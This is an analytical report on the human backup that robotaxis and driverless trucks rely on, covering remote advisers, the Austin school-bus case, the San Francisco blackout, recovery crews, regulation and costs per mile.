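The ratio has probably changed since February. November's recall covered 4,488 cars, which would mean one adviser for every 64 cars if Waymo had hired no more advisers since then. But Waymo said in February that it would adjust its staffing as the fleet grew and requests for help became less frequent. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) noted in September that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes private. The company also declined to give San Francisco officials a ratio in March.

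### How long the signal takes

The delays in the table come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They include only the signal's one-way travel time, not the time the adviser needs to look and think.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Distance covered at 30 mph in the longest delay given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 6.7 metres |
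| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | Not given | 2.0 metres |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not given | 3.4 metres |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given | 2.7 metres |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it | Not given | 4.0 metres |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds | 4.5 metres |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

Markey's office regards this spread as a danger and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. It concedes that no research or federal standard establishes what delay would make remote *advice* unsafe. An answer takes several seconds in all, so an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines hardly matters when the car is stopped. Those several seconds are the larger problem when the car is moving, and a faster connection would barely shorten them.

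A lost connection is more serious. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all say that their cars can reach a safe stop without remote help, and Aurora says the same of its trucks. Markey's office replies that this assumes the car can find a safe place by itself. The objection is fair, because a car may lose its connection in the same place where it needs help. But it concerns the car's own fallback, so better remote staff would not resolve it.

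### What the companies won't disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, said that requests per mile had fallen substantially, and argued that people would learn little about the software from a raw count because the car often doesn't need the answer. May Mobility argued that companies count in different ways, so the numbers would mislead people.

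These are good reasons not to rank companies by their raw totals, but they don't do much to justify publishing nothing. A company could report how many times a car stayed where it was until a person answered, which would leave out the questions the software resolved alone. California's regulator already collects a related figure, the number of times a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its regular reports of these stops as confidential.

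Motional said that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that better lane changing had cut that share to about 6% by 2026. If other requests stayed as frequent as before, the total fell by almost 90%, but Motional didn't say whether they did. The figures therefore show only that engineers can nearly eliminate one type of request.

### Which failures remote help can cover

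Remote advice works best when the car has already stopped, knows that it is confused and can wait.

| Situation | Does the car ask for help? | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| It can't interpret a row of cones | Yes | Tell it which lane is open |
| A child runs out one second ahead | There is no time | Nothing until after the crash |
| It mistakes a closed lane for an open one | No | Nothing, unless someone else raises the alarm |
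| It loses its connection | It can't | Nothing until the connection returns |
| It has a fault that stops it driving | Usually, if it detects the fault | Send a crew |

Waymo agrees that its requests for remote help are not meant to avoid collisions in real time. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, the adviser became involved only after the car had hit the child, according to the NTSB.

The share of the car's mistakes that advice can prevent is the product of three smaller shares:

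mistakes prevented = share the car notices × share with enough time × share answered correctly

As an invented example, suppose a car detects 60% of its mistakes, 80% of those leave enough time for a remote adviser to help, and advisers answer 99% of questions correctly. Advice then prevents about 48% of the mistakes. Perfect answers would raise this by only half a percentage point, while detecting 90% of mistakes would raise it to 71%. Better training for advisers would therefore do little about cars that drive into closed lanes without detecting the mistake.

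### A wrong answer in Austin

A car that stops and asks for help can still go wrong if the adviser makes a mistake, as in the Austin school-bus case. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

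An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote adviser in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past. The adviser answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed.

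The software was right to stop, and the car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there until the bus withdrew its stop arms. The human backup's advice caused the violation. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject bad advice, and Markey's office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. Waymo's claim is compatible with this case if the software mainly rejects advice that would lead to a collision. It can refuse a path that crosses a cyclist it has detected. But it requested help with the bus because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it may have had no firm basis for overruling the answer.

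Markey's office also asked whether the adviser had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. Only Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold foreign licences, and this adviser was in Michigan. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the bus was already stopped with its signals on when the first cars passed it, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown that. The adviser may have misread the video, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. Waymo grades its advisers on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, but no evidence links that to this case.

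The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that its final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo says it withdraws an adviser's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. An adviser's wrong answer can't explain any school-bus violations in which the car sent no request for help.

Human error limits how reliable such a system can be. Suppose a car refers one stopped school bus in ten to remote advisers, who wrongly clear it to go 1% of the time. The advice alone would then cause one illegal pass per 1,000 buses, even if the software handled the other nine in ten perfectly. A company could require two advisers to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If they erred independently, the rate would fall to one in 100,000. In practice both would see the same video, so the gain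 would be smaller. A cheaper rule would be to keep the car stopped whenever waiting is safe and the software has not ruled out that the signals are on.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they stop and then take turns with other traffic. They sometimes also asked an adviser to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

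Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the outage in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 3 pm, the company began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. By about 5 pm, the cars were sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers were slow to arrive. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of them the next day.

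Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. Several accounts of the blackout misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, such as waits in traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

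According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, their director testified, as reported in The Voice of San Francisco. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

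In this case, the software's dependence on people was a bigger problem than its driving. It had a correct rule for dark signals and used it thousands of times, but a safety check made some cars wait for an adviser who was busy with other cars. Two weeks after the filing, Waymo told Markey that its software keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice. At a dark signal, though, one of those decisions could be to stay where it was until an adviser answered.

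### How the queue grows

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose all 70 advisers are available to San Francisco and each request takes 30 seconds. Suppose also that 800 cars are on the road, and each drives for three minutes after one answer before it needs another. Waymo gave the staff number of 70 two months later, and the other figures are assumptions.

Answers: 70 / 0.5 minutes = 140 a minute

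Requests: 800 / 3 minutes ≈ 267 a minute

At first, the queue grows by about 127 cars a minute. Its growth slows because waiting cars don't send new requests, and it levels off when requests have fallen to 140 a minute. At that point, 140 × 3 = 420 cars are driving and the other 380, almost half the fleet, are stopped. Each stop lasts an average of 380 / 140 ≈ 2.7 minutes. In the model, the queue gets close to this level within about ten minutes.

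The real queue would probably be worse. Advisers also have to serve other cities, and not all of them are certified for every type of request. Stopped robotaxis also block each other, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out from photographs of the blackout. Staff may therefore need to free particular cars first. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may give a car permission to go while the car in front of it is still waiting.

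More staff would reduce the waiting, but eliminating it would take about 115 advisers, two thirds more than the model includes. Halving the number of requests would work just as well. If each car drove for six minutes between requests, 800 cars would send at most 133 a minute, which 70 advisers could handle.

### Why a shared cause defeats a small staff

On an ordinary day, a small staff can serve a large fleet because the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request every half hour on average, or 100 a minute altogether. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about √100 = 10. A staff that can answer 140 a minute can therefore handle a surge four standard deviations above the average, which chance alone almost never produces.

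Requests for help are not independent during a blackout, because one event confuses hundreds of cars at once, much as one fault can disable two sensors. Growth can make this problem worse. As a fleet grows, random swings in requests shrink relative to the total, so a company that plans for ordinary days will need fewer advisers per car. It will then be more short-staffed when something affects every car in a city.

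Events other than blackouts could also disrupt many cars at once. An earthquake could damage roads all over a city, a mobile network could fail and cut the cars off from their advisers, and a faulty software update could make the whole fleet send the same needless request. These events can also cause a surge of calls to the hotline for first responders, because police and firefighters call it when the cars are stuck.

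### What Waymo changed

After the blackout, Waymo mostly worked on reducing requests for remote help. Its staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, which makes the cars more likely to treat dark signals there as routine and cross without requesting help. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides.

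Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their notices to avoid an area, but its representative could not commit to that at the hearing.

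The queue model suggests that cutting requests was the right priority. Marking a blackout should prevent a repeat of this failure, but it will help less with an event that nobody has prepared for. In August, Waymo's cars were still encountering situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Zoox tracks how busy its advisers are and can offer fewer robotaxis when they are under strain. This limits the queue for help whatever the cause, though it doesn't free cars that are already stuck. Aurora has its trucks pull off the road safely if nobody answers, so that a truck waiting for a reply doesn't block a lane. A dense city has fewer places to do this than a freeway with a shoulder.

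Tesla used the blackout to promote its own service. It told the California regulator that remote staff in the US know local road rules better and have better connections than Waymo's staff in the Philippines (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). Waymo told the city that its advisers' location made no difference that day. The evidence favours Waymo, because the cars were waiting for a free adviser, and an American workforce of the same size would have had the same backlog. Using foreign staff may still raise questions about security and legal oversight, but it doesn't explain the delays during the blackout or the wrong answer in Austin.

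### Crews that recover stranded cars

If remote advice can't get a car moving, someone has to go to it. According to Waymo's help page, its Roadside Assistance crew should reach a stranded car within a few minutes and drive the passenger to their destination. Until the crew arrives, Waymo's support staff talk to the passenger, who is told to stay seated with the belt fastened but may get out. Motional also sends field staff when its advisers can't solve a problem remotely.

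During the blackout, Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two more. A crew that normally arrives in minutes would have had to drive through the gridlock. If each retrieval took one crew an hour, ten crews would have needed more than six hours to collect the 62 cars. Recovery crews are therefore vulnerable to the same shared causes as remote advisers, and sending extra crews takes longer than transferring questions to another office.

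Police and firefighters deal with stalled driverless cars when remote help fails. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its cars. A San Francisco fire chief told a hearing that firefighters can ask the company to move a stalled car, but they can't always get through, and the remote staff sometimes can't move it. City officials object that their crews have become "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed that it relies on them too much.

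The day before that hearing, a Waymo got in the way of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer drove it clear, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The officer could do this because the car had a steering wheel and pedals. Some of Tesla's robotaxis have neither, so moving one in an emergency would take a remote operator, a tow truck or another set of controls that people at the scene know how to use.

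## How long human backup will be needed

Several robotaxi services already run with nobody in the driver's seat, but none is known to run without staff whom its cars can contact, or without a way to get someone to a stranded car. How long driverless cars will need people therefore depends on the kind of backup. The durations in the table are estimates based on the evidence in the rest of this section.

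| Human backup | Who does without it | Under what limits | How long the need is likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the driver's seat | Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Aurora's trucks and part of Tesla's fleet | Chosen areas or routes, and no freeways for Waymo | Over for these services, but some years for private cars, new companies and new types of road |
| Someone watching each car constantly | Waymo | The same areas | Over for Waymo |
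| Someone the car can contact | Nobody | – | Into the 2030s |
| A crew that can reach the car | Nobody | – | Indefinitely |

### Taking the person out of the seat

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, well before its current American rivals. Tesla began in Austin in June 2025 with "safety monitors" in the passenger seats, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). Tesla has since removed many of them, but The Standard (2026) reported that some of its Model Y robotaxis still carried one in October 2026. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in a carriage-style vehicle with no steering wheel.

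Motional removed its safety drivers in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, nine months after Uber began offering rides in Motional's cars. The driverless cars serve only the downtown district, certain shopping and entertainment areas, and set pick-up points on the Strip, according to The Straits Times. On 24 November, Nuro began driverless tests in four Silicon Valley cities with its partners Uber and the carmaker Lucid. The companies had tested with a human operator since December 2025. Uber employees will ride next, and the public launch has been delayed from 2026 to early 2027, De Boer reported in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*.

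Both companies thus kept someone in the seat for a little under a year in their latest vehicle or service, after many years of developing the software. That is a reasonable guide to how long an experienced newcomer needs, but it doesn't show that either company removed the person at the right time, because neither has since driven enough miles to have a useful crash record.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora still had people on board in July 2025. This weakened the case for investing in it, since a truck that needs a paid attendant saves little money. By October 2026 it had driven more than 500,000 driverless miles, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* Its trucks keep to set freight routes, such as the interstate between Dallas and Houston. If they had no serious crashes in those 500,000 miles, the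 3/N rule would show only that their rate was below six per million miles, and that limit is far too loose to compare them with human truckers.

Truckers also do more than drive. Federal rules require them to place warning triangles around a truck that has stopped on the shoulder, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. In October 2026 regulators let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of truckers and safety groups, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

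The evidence from China is thinner. Baidu launched its robotaxis with remote operators who could take control, according to The Irish Times. An anonymous commenter on an essay by the safety researcher Phil Koopman repeats a claim that Chinese companies now have more than ten cars per remote supervisor. This is hearsay, but if it is true, those supervisors can't be watching every car closely.

### A car with no controls

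Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater that began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Nobody on board can take over, so Tesla has to rely on the software, its remote staff and people who come to the car.

About 573 Cybercabs were on the road in Austin in November, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Tesla doesn't let them drive late at night. Since 13 November it has taken orders from invited private buyers, who pay $29,990 plus $299 a month. Their cars will work only in Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida, and the owners will never supervise them, unlike the 1.7 million customers who use Full Self-Driving.

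Police and firefighters can use a Cybercab's touchscreen to move it after an exterior camera verifies their identification, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. This lets them clear a route for an ambulance without a steering wheel, but presumably not if the car's computer has failed.

The day after the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's claim that the car meets federal safety standards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the standards date from when every car had a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a control that the driver operates by foot. NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions, including whether it had fitted temporary controls for certification and then removed them. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked the agency to keep its answers confidential. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears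 Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the company's public filing contains no information about those answers.

Tesla says the Cybercab meets every standard and needs no exemption. Zoox obtained an exemption for its own vehicle, which limits the company to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any rule. The audit covers the car's equipment, so even a favourable result would not show how often the software needs help.

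### Why Koopman expects remote staff to stay

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In an essay first published in February 2025, *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he predicted that companies would not eliminate human drivers completely this decade, and probably not in the next one.

He gives two reasons. First, machine learning is vulnerable to rare situations with severe consequences, and he doubts that newer AI models will make the cars acceptably safe on their own any time soon. Second, even a safe car will sometimes stop because it can't handle what is ahead, and a person then has to help it continue.

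The second reason is more persuasive, since a car can be very safe and still get stuck. The first reason supports remote help only where the car notices its problem in time, and Koopman attributes many robotaxi incidents to cars that did not detect that they should ask for help. He also estimates that a person taking over mid-emergency might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand the situation. By his account, the car must therefore reach a stable state on its own first.

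Koopman also rejects the companies' distinction between assisting and driving. In San Francisco, a remote adviser told a Waymo that a traffic light was green when it was red. The car entered the intersection and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle, though nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is a driver. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he suggests that a Waymo asking for help may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds.

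The label fits badly, because an adviser doesn't watch the road continuously and can't take the wheel. But Koopman is right that advisers share responsibility for safety. The adviser who misread the school bus in Austin caused a violation that the car would have avoided by waiting.

Some people in the industry reached similar conclusions earlier. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, told reporters in 2022 that he saw no reason ever to remove the remote staff, because they gave customers peace of mind, according to The National. His reason has little to do with weak software. Lifts also have emergency phones, though they don't need operators. Koosha Kaveh, whose British company Imperium Drive used remote operators, thought unusual cases would become rarer but never disappear.

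Those who expect the need for human backup to shrink quickly can point to progress at Waymo, which says its cars ask for help much less often per mile than they used to. Tesla's head of AI also said in October 2026 that building up the Cybercab fleet would not be much of a challenge once regulators had approved it. Both sides could be right, because a company can need less help per mile and still employ more helpers as its fleet grows. If Waymo grows from about 4,500 cars to the 20,000 it plans by the end of 2027, requests per car will have to fall by 78% to keep the total number of requests from rising.

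### How earlier forecasts turned out

The forecasts from 2018 to 2022 in this table come from The National.

| Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | General Motors: a car without a steering wheel in Cruise's ride service in 2019 | It never entered service |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Between about 1,300 and 1,500 Tesla vehicles on the Texas register in November, depending on the report |
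| 2022 | Musk: self-driving cars "this year" | Robotaxi rides began in 2025, with monitors |
| 2022 | Kaveh: no fully autonomous cars even decades from now | Correct so far |
| 2025 | Koopman: no complete removal of humans this decade | Correct so far |
| 2026 | Musk: unsupervised Full Self-Driving worldwide in 2027 | Open |
| 2026 | Tesla: Cybercabs delivered to buyers by the end of the year | First deliveries expected this month |
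| 2026 | Aurora: 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and 30,000 by 2030 | Open |

Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a 2023 crash, and its robotaxi service never returned, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Cars did eventually run without a driver in the seat, but years later than companies had promised. In 2019, Musk forecast more than 600 times as many driverless cars as there were Teslas on the Texas register seven years later. His forecasts are unusually optimistic, so his record is a poor guide to other companies' plans.

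Kaveh and Koopman have done better, partly because they made easier predictions. A single remote employee in 2030 would prove Koopman right, even if that person looked after 10,000 cars. A more useful forecast would estimate how many cars each person will support, or how many minutes of help a car will need per 1,000 miles.

Aurora expects to build 20 trucks a week from early December 2026. At that pace it would have about 4,400 by the end of 2030. To reach its target of 30,000 by then, it would have to build trucks about seven times as fast on average. Whether it succeeds could depend on demand for trucks as well as the software.

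### What the law requires

California has the most detailed American rules. Under regulations adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The mileage alone proves little, because by the 3/N rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that there were fewer than 60 such crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

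The rules also require some human backup, however good the software becomes. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. When officials close off an emergency area, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. Remote advisers need training and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign.

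The California DMV's January draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires each company to explain how it decides how many people it needs, but doesn't set a number of cars per adviser. It also requires continuous monitoring of each car's status and connection, which a computer can do. If a company's cars cause concern, the department can order the company to put people back in them.

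Another law, Senate Bill 1246, takes effect in July 2028. Companies will have to send a technician immediately when a car is stuck, blocks traffic or has crashed, and will face penalties of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). California previously had no such requirement, as Conklin (2026) noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. The office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's sponsor, cited a driverless car that was stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

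The same law requires remote *drivers* to work in the United States, so Koopman's dispute about the word has legal consequences. If California treated advisers as drivers, Waymo could no longer use its staff in the Philippines to advise cars in the state. The January draft makes that unlikely, because its definition of remote driving lists braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gears, none of which Waymo's advisers do.

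An earlier version of the bill would have required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ignored how often the cars ask for help and the difference between driving a car remotely and advising it. The objection is sound, because a fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty even if most of them had nothing to do, compared with the 70 Waymo had in February. The real problem is how long cars wait for an answer, and a limit on that wait would address it more directly than a staffing ratio.

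Texas's rules focus on the car. Since May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Their vehicles must be able to obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). The state can restrict or revoke the authorisation.

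Washington, D.C., still allows automated cars only for testing, with a safety driver behind the wheel. A bill to change this failed in November 2026 when a council committee split 3–3. Ibrahim reported in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that opponents were mainly worried about jobs. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required a human in heavy driverless trucks, and the Teamsters union sued in August 2026 to overturn the rules that now allow these trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Some places may therefore keep requiring a human in the vehicle long after the software can drive safely without one.

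Federal regulators are moving in the opposite direction. Abraham reports in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* that NHTSA has begun eight revisions of standards written for human drivers, such as those for brake pedals and mirrors. In its September 2026 strategy, the Transportation Department also promises work on performance standards for automated driving, but the strategy creates no binding duties. In July, NHTSA told developers that their cars were repeatedly getting in the way of emergency crews and that it expected the developers to fix this. A bill in Congress would require a 24-hour emergency hotline but is unlikely to pass this session.

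Several laws abroad assign responsibility to a person or operator outside the car. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the system off remotely and approve manoeuvres. The EU's 2022 regulation covers the technical approval of fully automated vehicles and leaves their use on the road largely to national law. Under Britain's 2024 Act, a car with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let driverless taxis use remote safety staff with a city's consent, but require at least one staff member for every three cars. If the reported ratio of more than ten cars per staff member is accurate, either the practice or the guidelines must have changed.

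### What human backup costs per mile

The cost of the staff who support the cars is

cost per mile = hourly cost of one person / (cars on the road per person × average speed)

The table assumes that each person costs $30 an hour and that the cars average 20 mph.

| Cars on the road per person | Cost per mile | Cost of 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $6 million |
| 3 | $0.50 | $2 million |
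| 10 | $0.15 | $600,000 |
| 17 | $0.09 | $350,000 |
| 100 | $0.015 | $60,000 |

Excluding parked cars, Waymo was close to the row for 17 cars in February 2026. At the assumed wages, its remote advice would have cost about 88 cents a ride, or less if its Philippine staff earn less than $30 an hour. This excludes the cost of crews.

A company makes most of the saving by going from one car per person to ten, which saves $5.4 million over 4 million miles. Going from 17 to 100 saves only $290,000. The company therefore has a strong reason to remove the person from the car but a much weaker one to eliminate its last remote advisers. It also has a reason to keep spare staff for events like the San Francisco blackout.

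Removing the driver from a truck saves time as well as wages. Federal rules limit a trucker to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift, but a driverless truck can run almost 24 hours a day.

People may always handle some rare situations because their help can cost less than improving the software. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and meets one harmless but confusing situation, such as an oddly parked lorry, once per million miles. Advisers would help 200 times a year, and at two minutes each time, this would cost $200. If engineers needed $200,000 to teach the software to handle the situation, the savings would take 1,000 years to cover that expense.

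Engineering is a better investment than this example suggests, because the long tail contains many such situations and a general improvement in the software may resolve hundreds of them at once. It is also a better investment when mistakes are dangerous. If one wrong answer in 1,000 led to a crash costing $1 million, those 200 requests would cause an average of $200,000 of damage a year, and the repair would pay for itself in one year. Companies can sensibly leave oddly parked lorries to their advisers, but they should try to make the software handle school buses without help.

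### What can replace a person

A company can compensate for some of its software's weaknesses without human backup by keeping the car out of difficult conditions or making it drive more slowly or stop sooner.

Narrowing the operational design domain works when the company knows the weakness and can predict where or when it will matter. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways removes the danger to workers in closed freeway lanes without adding advisers. Narrowing the domain works less well for school buses, which stop all over a city, or for a police officer who starts directing traffic after a crash. The company would have to give up most of its service to avoid every street where these might appear.

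Driving more slowly helps when the car only needs more time to respond correctly. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the lower speed can prevent a collision. But a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will still enter it at 25 mph. Driving slowly on a freeway also creates a hazard.

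Stopping early can replace the person in the seat if the car detects the problem and has somewhere safe to stop. It doesn't replace the remote adviser or the crew, and may increase the need for both, because a more cautious car gets stuck more often. Koopman warns that judging a company by how rarely its cars request help could push the company to make them request it too rarely.

None of these people or measures reliably protects against a mistake that the car doesn't detect in a place the company expected it to handle. Better remedies are to change the software or test it more thoroughly before release.

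Roadside crews will be needed even if the software becomes flawless, because tyres will still go flat and other drivers will hit parked robotaxis. Human drivers call recovery trucks for the same reasons.
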